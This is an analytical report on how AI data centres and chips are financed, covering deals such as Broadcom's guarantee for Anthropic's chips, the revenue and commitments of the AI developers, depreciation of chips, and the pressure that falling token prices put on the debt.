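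CoreWeave has reduced the risk by asking customers to pay early. It told investors in November that customers had prepaid on 70 percent of its deals in 2026 and that it would collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the next three months. Prepayments bring in cash without new loans, but the same customers will pay less later. Some of the loan agreements account for this by deducting prepayments from a contract's value.

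Each deal pays its lenders first, so CoreWeave's parent company must pay its ordinary bondholders and suppliers with what is left. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43 to 62 percent of the principal CoreWeave must repay in 2027 is owed on debt other than the deal loans. The company says it does not intend to sell more unsecured bonds through 2027 at current yields, so it is counting on prepayments, supplier credit and its own cash flow.

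Nvidia, which supplies CoreWeave and owns shares in it, has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity. This offers some help if customers leave. The promise runs until 13 April 2032, according to Varghese's *CoreWeave, Nvidia sign $6.3 billion order for cloud computing capacity* (2025). Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reports that Nvidia said the agreement guarantees computing capacity will be available when needed. For lenders, the promise suggests that the chips will still bring in some revenue after the first contracts end.

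But the promise is small compared with CoreWeave's debts. Its initial value is $6.3 billion over six and a half years, or less than $1 billion a year, and the total is smaller than the March loan alone. RCR Wireless' *Nvidia commits $6.3B for CoreWeave's unused cloud capacity* notes that it also comes with conditions. The promise could help CoreWeave through a gap between customers, but it alone would not rescue the company if demand collapsed.

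### Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chips

In June 2026 investors led by Apollo and Blackstone agreed to provide about $35 billion for chips that Anthropic will use. Anthropic wanted more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps to make, but it had never issued a corporate bond and was not yet profitable.

A new special purpose vehicle borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so that the debt does not run far ahead of the chips that back it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes three groups of lenders:

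| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Does Broadcom cover losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75 percent | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5 percent | No |

Apollo's financing arm added $800 million of its own equity, according to 张, in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，"AI闭环"越滚越多？*, a Chinese-language account of the deal.

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. Proceeds from a sale go to the A1 and A2 lenders first, and Broadcom covers what they are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. If the vehicle owed these lenders $20 billion and the chips sold for $8 billion, Broadcom would pay the remaining $12 billion and the B lenders would get nothing.

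Broadcom's guarantee made most of the loan much cheaper. The A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B lenders, which saves the borrower up to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI points out that this figure overstates the value of the guarantee, because the A2 lenders also get their money back first.

Hepp argues in Chicago Booth that the guarantee is weakest in the conditions that would trigger it. Anthropic would be most likely to stop paying if demand for AI fell sharply. Other AI developers might fail at the same time, and lenders would then be trying to sell many used chips to few buyers. The low prices would increase the amount Broadcom owed. Broadcom would also be selling fewer new AI chips, so it would have less money to pay with. Hepp compares the guarantee to those that bond insurers gave on complex securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The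 insurers could not cope when many of the securities failed together.

This danger depends on why Anthropic fails. If it lost its customers to OpenAI or Google, computing power would still be in demand. Broadcom could find another user for the chips, its sales would hold up and it could probably honor the guarantee. The lenders have protection against the failure of one AI developer, but much less against a slump across the industry.

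Broadcom has less financial room for the guarantee than Nvidia would. It had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion of cash in early May 2026, and 张 reports that S&P expected the guarantee to weaken its credit slightly. In October banks and Blackstone arranged another $63 billion to finance Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic. That deal includes about $43.5 billion of senior debt supported by Broadcom, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*.

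If Broadcom's support covers all of that senior debt, its guarantees for Anthropic could reach $72.5 billion on paper, nearly four times its cash in May. It should never owe the full amount, because the chips would have some resale value and the first debt will shrink while the second is still being drawn. But Moody's warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom did several such deals in a short time. Broadcom and its partners plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts for AI developers through 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *Apollo Leads $35 Billion Capital Solution for Broadcom AI XPV Platform* (2026). At the first deal's price of about $35 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $700 billion.

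Five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for the chips. Fluidstack will rent the data centres and supply the space to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Despite this, the debt at one site, Lake Mariner, pays 7.75 percent interest, which Epoch AI suggests may reflect the risk of construction delays and the limits of Google's support.

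### Does circular financing inflate demand?

In circular financing, suppliers fund their own customers by investing in them, lending to them, guaranteeing their debts or promising to buy back whatever they cannot sell. The Next Web (2026) describes the Anthropic deal as a chipmaker "underwriting the demand for its own chips". Critics fear that such sales make demand look stronger than it is, because customers might have bought or paid less without the help.

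Suppliers in many industries help their customers pay. Car makers, for example, run finance companies that lend to buyers. Those sales are real as long as the buyers can repay the loans from their wages. The same test applies to AI, where money from users must eventually cover the payments.

Nvidia's deal with Lambda, another company that rents out GPUs, does worst on this test. Nvidia agreed to pay Lambda $1.5 billion to rent 18,000 GPUs, RCR Wireless reports, so it can sell chips to Lambda and then pay to use them. The rental is a normal business expense if Nvidia's engineers need the computing power, but it is not evidence that anyone outside Nvidia wants the chips.

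Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave is easier to defend. Nvidia pays only for capacity that other customers do not want, so it pays nothing while CoreWeave's data centres are full. Large payments by Nvidia would be a clear sign of too little demand. The promise may still encourage overbuilding, because lenders would be more cautious if they bore the whole risk.

In the Anthropic deal, outside investors supply the cash, with Broadcom providing only a guarantee. Epoch AI thinks this kind of finance works. It stresses that investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, and that Anthropic's annualised revenue, about $9 billion when 2025 ended, had passed $47 billion by the following May. Once all the chips are in place, repaying $34.5 billion over five years at about 6 percent interest would cost roughly $8 billion a year. That is equal to almost all of Anthropic's annualised revenue at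 the end of 2025, but only about a sixth of it by May.

This is good evidence that users are paying for a large part of the demand, but it does not prove that Anthropic could have bought as many chips without help. The unprotected notes were only 13 percent of the debt, and investors might have refused to lend the other $30 billion on the same terms. Anthropic also has many other costs and was still reporting steep losses in October.

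A supplier's guarantee also works like a discount because it lowers the interest rate on the debt. If the A2 debt is fully drawn and then repaid in equal yearly installments, the lower rate is worth at most about $2 billion over five years, or 8 percent of the $24 billion. A discount of that size is too small to suggest that the demand is mostly fake. However, the estimate relies on how lenders price the risk in a boom, and the guarantee could cost Broadcom far more in a slump.

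These connections are risky even though demand is real today. Google's parent, Alphabet, owns about 14 percent of Anthropic, helps design the chips Anthropic uses and supports the rent on Anthropic's data centres. If Anthropic failed, Alphabet could lose the value of its shares, a large customer and money on its guarantees at the same time. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that trouble at one company can spread through such ties to chip designers, cloud providers and data-centre owners. Lenders may also struggle to check whether revenue from users will cover the payments. 张, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that some investors who bid for the June deal had not seen Anthropic's financial results.

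## Does AI earn enough to pay for the investment?

Users already pay AI developers enough to cover a good part of their current computing bills, but the developers have promised to spend far more than their current income could support. Anthropic and OpenAI provide the best evidence because they rent much of the new capacity and get most of their income from people and businesses that pay to use AI. Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it had to publish them before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

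### What the two big developers earn

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It had been $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company mainly blames short-term computing contracts, which cost it "significantly more" than multi-year ones. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the cost of this short-term computing at $5.0 billion for the third quarter, or about 29 percent of revenue.

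The quarter's costs also included $2 billion to match employees' donations. Without that, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor guide to the business, because about $21.9 billion of it came from a rise in the estimated value of notes and similar instruments that investors could turn into shares.

The longer trend is favorable. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55 percent of its revenue a year later. Most of the computing goes into developing new models. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research and $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. (Those two sums come to 74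 percent of revenue, so they probably include costs that the 55 percent leaves out.) Anthropic could therefore make a large profit for a while if it stopped developing models, but its customers would soon have reason to move to a competitor.

Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $447.5 billion of this falls before the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity. Many of its customers, however, can cut their usage or leave with little notice, and in June its signed contracts covered only about $10.8 billion in future revenue.

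Anthropic's bills through 2030 average about $105 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by about 5 percent a quarter, or 20 percent a year, for total revenue over the period to match the bills. To keep the bills at 55 percent of revenue, it would have to grow by about 11 percent a quarter, or 50 percent a year, reaching roughly $380 billion a year by late 2030. In the latest quarter, revenue grew by 47 percent, even after price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million.

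Anthropic could end up paying less or more than the total. Of that total, $213.8 billion is for deals that Anthropic can cancel or that depend on conditions not yet met. But it also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts that have no fixed amount and are not in the total.

OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. It had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company's annualized revenue, an estimate of a year's sales at the current pace, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was no higher than two months earlier and about 20 percent below what the company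 had hoped for.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments through 2030 at $750 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI projects a total cash shortfall of about $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. OpenAI will therefore depend on investors for years, and it has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round.

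| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at an annual rate | $68 billion | About $50 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Spending commitments through 2030 | $447.5 billion | $750 billion |
| Annual growth needed for revenue to equal commitments | About 20 percent | About 70 percent |

The last row assumes that growth is steady and that all of OpenAI's commitments fall between 2027 and 2030. Even at that rate, neither company would have anything left for staff or other costs.

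### The same dollar in several accounts

The cloud companies' figures look stronger. Amazon's cloud sales grew by 39 percent in the third quarter, Newsroom America reported. The companies also have huge backlogs of signed contracts for services they have not yet delivered. The bank Citi estimated that the largest cloud companies' combined backlog was about $1.7 trillion at the end of June, up 151 percent in a year, according to the technology site Software Strategies Blog. Oracle alone reported a backlog of $664 billion for the following quarter.

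Adding these figures to the developers' revenue would count the same money more than once. Suppose users pay Anthropic $100. Anthropic spends $55 of it on computing from Google, and Google spends $30 of that on chips from Broadcom. Together, the three companies report revenue of $185, although users have paid only $100.

Backlogs double-count future payments in the same way. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The cloud companies include in their backlogs the same payments that Anthropic lists as commitments. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, points out that outsiders can't easily subtract the duplicates because the suppliers' filings include the largest deals only in bigger totals.

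A better test is to count only what users pay. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $118 billion a year at their latest pace. This excludes what Google, Microsoft and others earn from their own AI products.

Some of the cloud companies' AI revenue comes from investors rather than users. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in this year, and much of its spending goes on computing. Some investors are also suppliers, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD, which agreed to put $26 billion into Anthropic when it went public, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. That is about 22 percent of the $119.5 billion Anthropic raised, a total reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

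The backlogs depend heavily on the same two customers. The technology writer Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the boom, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have added more than $1 trillion to the backlogs of Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon (Zitron (2026), in *The Hater's Guide To AI Debt (Part 1)*). That would be nearly 60 percent of Citi's $1.7 trillion, or a little over 40 percent if Citi left out Oracle. Either way, much of the backlog depends on whether two companies can pay. The cloud companies are also paid only as they deliver capacity, so delays would postpone payment.

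Zitron calculates that OpenAI supplied about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue in its last financial year, but only a little more than 7 percent of its total revenue. Losing OpenAI would probably badly weaken the case for Microsoft's new data centres without threatening the company itself.

### What one campus has to earn

The $8.2 billion campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's example makes it possible to estimate how much revenue the investment needs. Its equipment costs $5.6 billion, and the building and power supply cost $2.6 billion. Suppose investors want a return of 8 percent a year, the building and power supply last 20 years, and the owner writes off each cost in equal yearly amounts. If the equipment lasts L years, the capital cost in the first year, in billions of dollars, is

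0.08 × 8.2 + 2.6/20 + 5.6/L

The first two terms come to about $0.79 billion. The third is $1.87 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $0.93 billion if it lasts six.

Electricity adds little to the cost. The news site gentic.news estimates that 100 megawatts of constant use costs about $44 million a year at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, so this campus would pay about $88 million. At 10 cents, it would pay about $175 million. The last column of the table shows how much a developer would have to collect from users if it spent 55 percent of its revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in early 2026.

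| Life of the equipment | First-year capital cost | With electricity at 5 cents | Revenue needed from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.7 billion | $2.7 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 4 years | $2.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 5 years | $1.9 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 6 years | $1.7 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.3 billion |

Staff, repairs and taxes would raise these figures. The capital cost falls in later years because the owner has less money tied up in the campus. If the owner instead recovered the money in equal annual payments, the capital cost would be about $2.4 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $1.5 billion if it lasts six.

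The table also assumes that the campus is full and opens on time. If customers rent only 80 percent of it, each rented unit of computing has to bring in 25 percent more. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* uses a model to estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 percent of its value.

The four largest spenders plan capital spending of about $730 billion for 2026, enough to buy about 90 of these campuses. The campuses would have to earn between $160 billion and $245 billion a year to pay for that one year's investment. If Anthropic and OpenAI spent 55 percent of their revenue on computing, they would pay all their suppliers about $65 billion a year in total. The comparison is rough because OpenAI spends more than that share, and the four companies also build warehouses, ordinary cloud services and systems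 for advertising. But the gap is wide enough that the four companies must be building for customers they expect to have later.

### How long do chips stay useful?

CoreWeave, like Alphabet, spreads the cost of its chips over six years. Sceptics quoted by gentic.news think Nvidia's Hopper chips will be commercially obsolete after three or four years, because the next generation, Blackwell, is two to three times as efficient. A shorter life would make reported profits much smaller. If the example campus brought in $2.5 billion a year and had no running costs except electricity, its yearly profit before interest would be about $1.3 billion with the equipment cost spread over six years and $0.4 billion with it spread over three.

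Defenders of the longer accounting lives can fairly say that changing them would not change the cash a company has spent. Amazon's negative free cash flow already reflects the full price of its chips, whatever life its accountants choose. The dispute matters more to shareholders who value a company by its profits, and to lenders who expect old chips to help repay a loan.

Old chips can also be worth running long after better ones appear. Once an owner has paid for them, the main cost of running them is electricity, which for the example campus is about 5 percent of the first-year capital cost even with six-year equipment. If rents fell by 80 percent, the owner would still do better renting the chips out than switching them off, but it could not earn back what it paid.

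Both sides can therefore be partly right. Suppose a chip works for six years but its rent falls by 30 percent a year. It earns about 74 percent of its lifetime income in the first three years, while equal yearly write-offs assign only half of its cost to those years. Early profits would then be overstated even though the six-year estimate of the chip's life was accurate.

Scarce electricity could shorten a chip's working life. If a data centre can't get a larger grid connection, every old chip takes up power that a new one could use to do two or three times as much work. The owner may replace the old chips early even though they still make money. This could be profitable, but the owner would still have to cover the cost of the discarded chips.

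Rental prices currently support the optimists. Anthropic pays more for short-term computing than for computing under long contracts, which suggests that capacity is scarce and owners of existing chips can charge high prices. That may change once the data centres under construction open.

There is less evidence on resale values, and lenders differ in how much they rely on them. Anthropic's payments on its June chip deal repay the debt over five years, so those lenders rely little on the chips' value in year six. CoreWeave's August lenders accepted more risk because their loan lasts longer than the average contract backing it. PREA, an association of property investors, warns that GPUs are losing value faster than their leases are running out.

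### How Gartner gets a $4.9 trillion gap

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, estimates that the owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return. It forecasts that at most $3.6 trillion of AI revenue will be attributable to the data centres, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion. It warns that owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of investment by the end of 2030, acknowledging that the assets will never earn back their cost.

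The forecast assumes that companies keep spending at their current pace, for a total of $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reports that annual spending would approach $2 trillion by 2030. Companies losing money on data centres on this scale would probably stop long before then. A cut in spending would shrink the gap, but it would also be the downturn that pessimists fear.

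The cut-off date matters even more. If the $8.5 trillion includes all of the capital spending, owners would have to recover the cost of chips bought in 2030 by the end of that year. Suppose they spend $0.5 trillion in 2025, $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.5 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, with two-thirds going on equipment that lasts six years and one-third on buildings that last twenty. At the end of 2030, about $4.6 trillion of that cost would still be on their books, to be earned back later. If the equipment lasted three years, $3.1 trillion would remain.

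Much of Gartner's gap could therefore be income that arrives after 2030. Gartner allows for this, since it expects owners to reach the 12 percent return at the end of 2032 at the earliest. If chips last only three years, owners have much less time to earn that income.

Gartner also assumes that most of the money from AI will go to companies that do not own data centres. Hong reports a forecast of $4.4 trillion of revenue from AI software, services and consumer products, of which no more than 30 percent is credited to the underlying investment. That share looks low for AI developers, since Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue on computing in early 2026 and most of that reaches the owners of chips and buildings. If the owners received 55 percent of the $4.4 trillion, they would get $1.1 trillion more, which would close less than a quarter of the gap. Many software companies surely spend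 a smaller share of their revenue on computing than Anthropic does.

Some of Gartner's figures are hard to reconcile. Thirty percent of $4.4 trillion is only $1.3 trillion, so the other $2.3 trillion of data-centre revenue must come from elsewhere. Rented AI computing would account for less than $0.5 trillion of that over the four years, assuming steady growth between Gartner's forecasts for that market of $66 billion in 2027 and $174 billion in 2030, which Gibson (2026) reports in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*. The 2027 forecast also looks too low, because Anthropic alone has $69.8 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, mostly for computing, though Gartner may put some of Anthropic's chip leases in another category.

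The 12 percent return is also a demanding target. Raising the required return from 8 to 12 percent adds $328 million to the example campus's first-year cost. A company that earned 8 percent would disappoint its shareholders but could still repay its lenders. Gartner's estimate that trillions are at risk of a write-down is therefore not a forecast of defaults.

Gartner's forecast for the weaker companies is better supported. Hyperscalers can use income from other businesses to support unprofitable data centres for years, while neoclouds need their chips to become profitable fairly soon. Gartner expects more than 80 percent of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030. It argues that most companies renting out AI computing won't recover their investment before a new generation of chips replaces the current one.

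### What lenders and builders seem to believe

Investors have been more hopeful about the industry. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had traced nearly $50 billion of debt supporting the plan, and lenders had agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue began to grow rapidly. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to limit the growth of computing in the near term.

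The interest rates give some idea of how lenders saw the risk. Investors without Broadcom's protection were paid an extra 2.75 percentage points, which would compensate them for about a 2.5 percent chance each year of losing everything, or about a 5 percent chance each year of losing half. These lenders evidently thought Anthropic would probably pay for the full five years.

The lenders needed to believe much less than the shareholders do, because a lender gets its money back if Anthropic keeps paying until 2031, even if Anthropic never makes a good profit. Most of the lenders also had a promise from Broadcom or Google. The study is good evidence that construction can continue, but weak evidence that the data centres will earn a reasonable return.

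Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use the investment itself as evidence. Their paper, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), asks how much more productive AI would have to become for today's spending to make sense. In their model a company adds capital until the last dollar of it earns just enough to cover its cost. Leaving aside the chance of later breakthroughs, the condition is

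α(z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

Here K is the amount of capital, z is productivity, α is the share of output that goes to capital, r is the return investors require, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. If r and δ stay the same, z/K must stay the same too, so a company that wants twice as much capital must expect twice the productivity.

Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five hyperscalers' capex will rise sevenfold, from $155 billion in 2022 to $1.09 trillion in 2027. Part of the increase is a temporary surge while the companies build up to the larger capital stock they want. In the model, the spending makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7.

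That rise alone would add about 5 percentage points to economic growth between now and 2030. The authors then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. With further jumps, the extra growth could reach 58 percentage points, and AI would make up 39 percent of the economy instead of 8 percent.

The paper assumes that companies invest sensibly, which pessimists dispute. If executives are building out of fear of falling behind, the figure of 2.7 measures how much they have overestimated AI. The model also assumes that finance adjusts without friction, so it can't include a wave of failed refinancing. It is useful for showing how much has to go right for the investment to pay off. Wachter and Wachter contrast their result with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7 percentage points over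 ten years. If Acemoglu is right, the companies have built far too much.

### Zitron's case and the growth in revenue

Zitron thinks they have. He argues that AI chips are extremely expensive, data centres take a long time to build, and the services cost a lot to run and "do not appear to generate much revenue". He writes that the hyperscalers spend almost all the cash from their operations on capex, and that their growing backlogs have not relieved the strain.

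Zitron's best argument is that the hyperscalers justify their spending with a backlog of orders from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can pay only if their own sales keep rising quickly or investors keep giving them money. Some of those investors are the hyperscalers themselves. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, its suppliers could lose hundreds of billions of dollars of expected revenue at about the same time, after they had already paid for many of the chips. OpenAI's flat sales and slow fundraising this autumn make this easier to imagine than when Zitron wrote in September.

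His claim that AI earns little is now out of date. Anthropic's revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, according to accounts it published in October and November. The money comes from a wide range of customers. More than 11,900 of them each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, according to the research firm Sacra. The five largest supplied about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none supplied more than 10 percent.

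Sacra also estimates that Anthropic's customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who left (a net revenue retention of about 900 percent). Businesses are unlikely to increase their spending this much on something they find useless, even if they might first buy it because it is fashionable. Many could still be experimenting, though, and budgets that grew this fast could also be cut quickly.

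The argument that revenue growth can pay for the investment is strongest for Anthropic and much weaker for the industry as a whole. Anthropic could keep its committed spending through 2030 at 55 percent of its revenue even if its growth fell from 47 percent a quarter to 11 percent. It also had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before it sold its shares. OpenAI has larger commitments through 2030, lower sales and no recent growth. If Anthropic is growing partly by taking OpenAI's customers, its success will help the cloud companies less than its accounts suggest, because the cloud companies are counting on both developers to pay.

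## Do falling model prices threaten the income behind the debt?

AI developers have promised to pay their suppliers fixed sums for years ahead, but the price of AI keeps falling. So far, use has grown enough that the developers' total income has risen anyway. The danger is greater for companies that borrowed to buy chips and will need new customers for those chips before the loan is repaid, because by then newer chips will do the same work for less.

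People who argue about falling AI prices often mean different things: the price of a token (the unit of text developers charge by, roughly three to four characters), the price of a fixed level of ability, the cost of a finished task or the hourly rent of a chip. During 2026, token prices fell sharply while chip rents rose.

### Token prices

Developers charge one price for input tokens, which a model reads, and a higher price for output tokens, which it writes. They charge much less for a "cache read", when a model goes back over text it has already processed. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, gives a timeline of list prices at the two companies, in dollars per million tokens:

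| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Output | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $0.50 |
| 24 July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, temporary cut | $4 | $20 | $0.40 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |

OpenAI's output price for this class of model fell by two-thirds in about three months, while the models improved. The output price of Luna, its cheapest model, fell further, from $6 in June to $1.20 after a cut in July and $0.50 for a new version in September.

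Flagship prices have held up better. In early September, Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagships both cost $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. Tunguz notes in *There’s not enough AI* that the output price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Over a longer period, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that list prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. These are falls of about 47 and 36 percent a year, much slower than this summer's cuts.

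The average price also depends on which models customers choose. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway through which businesses send requests to many developers' models. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that customers paid almost 20 percent more per token in May than in April. The average was flat in June and fell by 13.6 percent in July, which left it slightly above April's level. Woolf reports that it was down to 43.3 percent of April's level by the October edition, so nearly all of the fall came after July. Total spending still rose, which means customers must have more than doubled their use.

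### The price of a given ability

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, was falling by a factor of 13 each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents next year at the same quality.

Other estimates vary widely. Earlier work by Epoch AI found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) found 5-fold to 10-fold. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of matching GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years, or roughly 32-fold a year. Prices fall this fast partly because small models catch up with large ones. Epoch AI explains that developers can train a small model on a large one's output and then run the small one for less.

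Few customers keep buying last year's level of ability, so their bills do not fall 13-fold. Demirer and colleagues studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Throughout 2025 the average price paid stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Customers used the falling price of ability to upgrade to better models, and the median score per token on an index of ability rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

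Suppose a company spends $1,000 a month on AI. A year later it could get the same results for about $77. If it instead moves to a new model at the old price per token and uses 50 percent more tokens, it will spend $1,500 a month. Firms surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026) have been doing something like this. They spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026.

Epoch AI's figure is a better guide to how fast a developer's existing models lose their value if it stops releasing better ones.

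### The cost of a finished task

An AI agent is a model that does a job in many steps and rereads the whole conversation so far at each step. Woolf estimates that cache reads make up 96 to 99 percent of token use in agentic coding, so a small change in the cache price can matter more than a large change in the headline prices.

Consider a coding job with 970,000 cache-read tokens, 20,000 new input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. At the listed prices it would cost 83.5 cents with Opus 5 and 47.4 cents with Opus 5.5, a fall of 43 percent, although the input and output prices fell by only 20 percent. This is close to Anthropic's own claim that Opus 5.5 costs about 40 percent less to run, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*

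Tasks can also become more expensive as customers give agents longer jobs. Gartner (2026) forecasts that the cost of running models for each agentic workflow will increase more than fivefold through 2028. If the price per token halves but an agent uses ten times as many tokens, the customer pays five times as much. That would be good for AI developers if the finished job is worth the extra money to the customer.

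### The rent of a chip

Chip rents fell in 2025 and recovered in 2026. They are usually tracked using the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites an index that fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, reports that rents on one-year contracts had risen by about 40 percent by spring 2026, partly because of demand for Anthropic's models. Rents have kept rising at several companies since. Runpod, a cloud company, raised its H100 price from $3.29 to $3.99 between August and October, according to IntuitionLabs.

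In November the median advertised price of an H100 without a long commitment was $3.92 an hour, according to Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. Nvidia's newer B200 cost $7.99. Sarı also compares chips by age:

| Chips released | Median hourly rent, October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 |

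The rise for the newest chips is partly due to more expensive models joining the group since 2024. The November figure is the midpoint between the prices of the B200 and a cheaper AMD chip. The 40 percent fall for the oldest chips is more informative, because nobody is adding new models to that group. All these figures are advertised prices, and large customers negotiate their own.

Rents can rise while token prices fall because each chip produces more tokens than before. The owner's hourly income from selling tokens is

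R = p × q × u

where p is the price of a million tokens, q is how many million the chip produces in an hour at full use, and u is the share of the time it is busy. If the token price halves but better software triples the chip's output, a busy chip earns 50 percent more.

### Why falling prices worry lenders

Loan payments are fixed in dollars, whatever happens to prices. Suppose the owner of the $8.2 billion campus borrowed the $5.6 billion cost of its equipment at 8 percent and agreed to repay it in five equal yearly payments. Each payment would be about $1.40 billion. If the equipment earned $2 billion in the first year, after running costs, and its income then fell by 20 percent a year, the owner would soon fall behind:

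| Year | Income | Loan payment | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 billion | $1.40 billion | $0.60 billion |
| 2 | $1.60 billion | $1.40 billion | $0.20 billion |
| 3 | $1.28 billion | $1.40 billion | −$0.12 billion |
| 4 | $1.02 billion | $1.40 billion | −$0.38 billion |
| 5 | $0.82 billion | $1.40 billion | −$0.58 billion |

Even if the owner had saved all of its early surplus, it would end up about $0.3 billion short.

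A long lease moves this problem to the tenant, as in Anthropic's five-year chip deal. Lenders to a neocloud with shorter contracts also have to worry about future rents. Fortune (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley thinks up to $300 billion of bonds funding neocloud construction would be vulnerable if token prices fell.

A glut of computing capacity could push rents very low. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The data centre's owner would therefore keep selling capacity even at very low rents, as owners of fibre-optic cables did after 2000.

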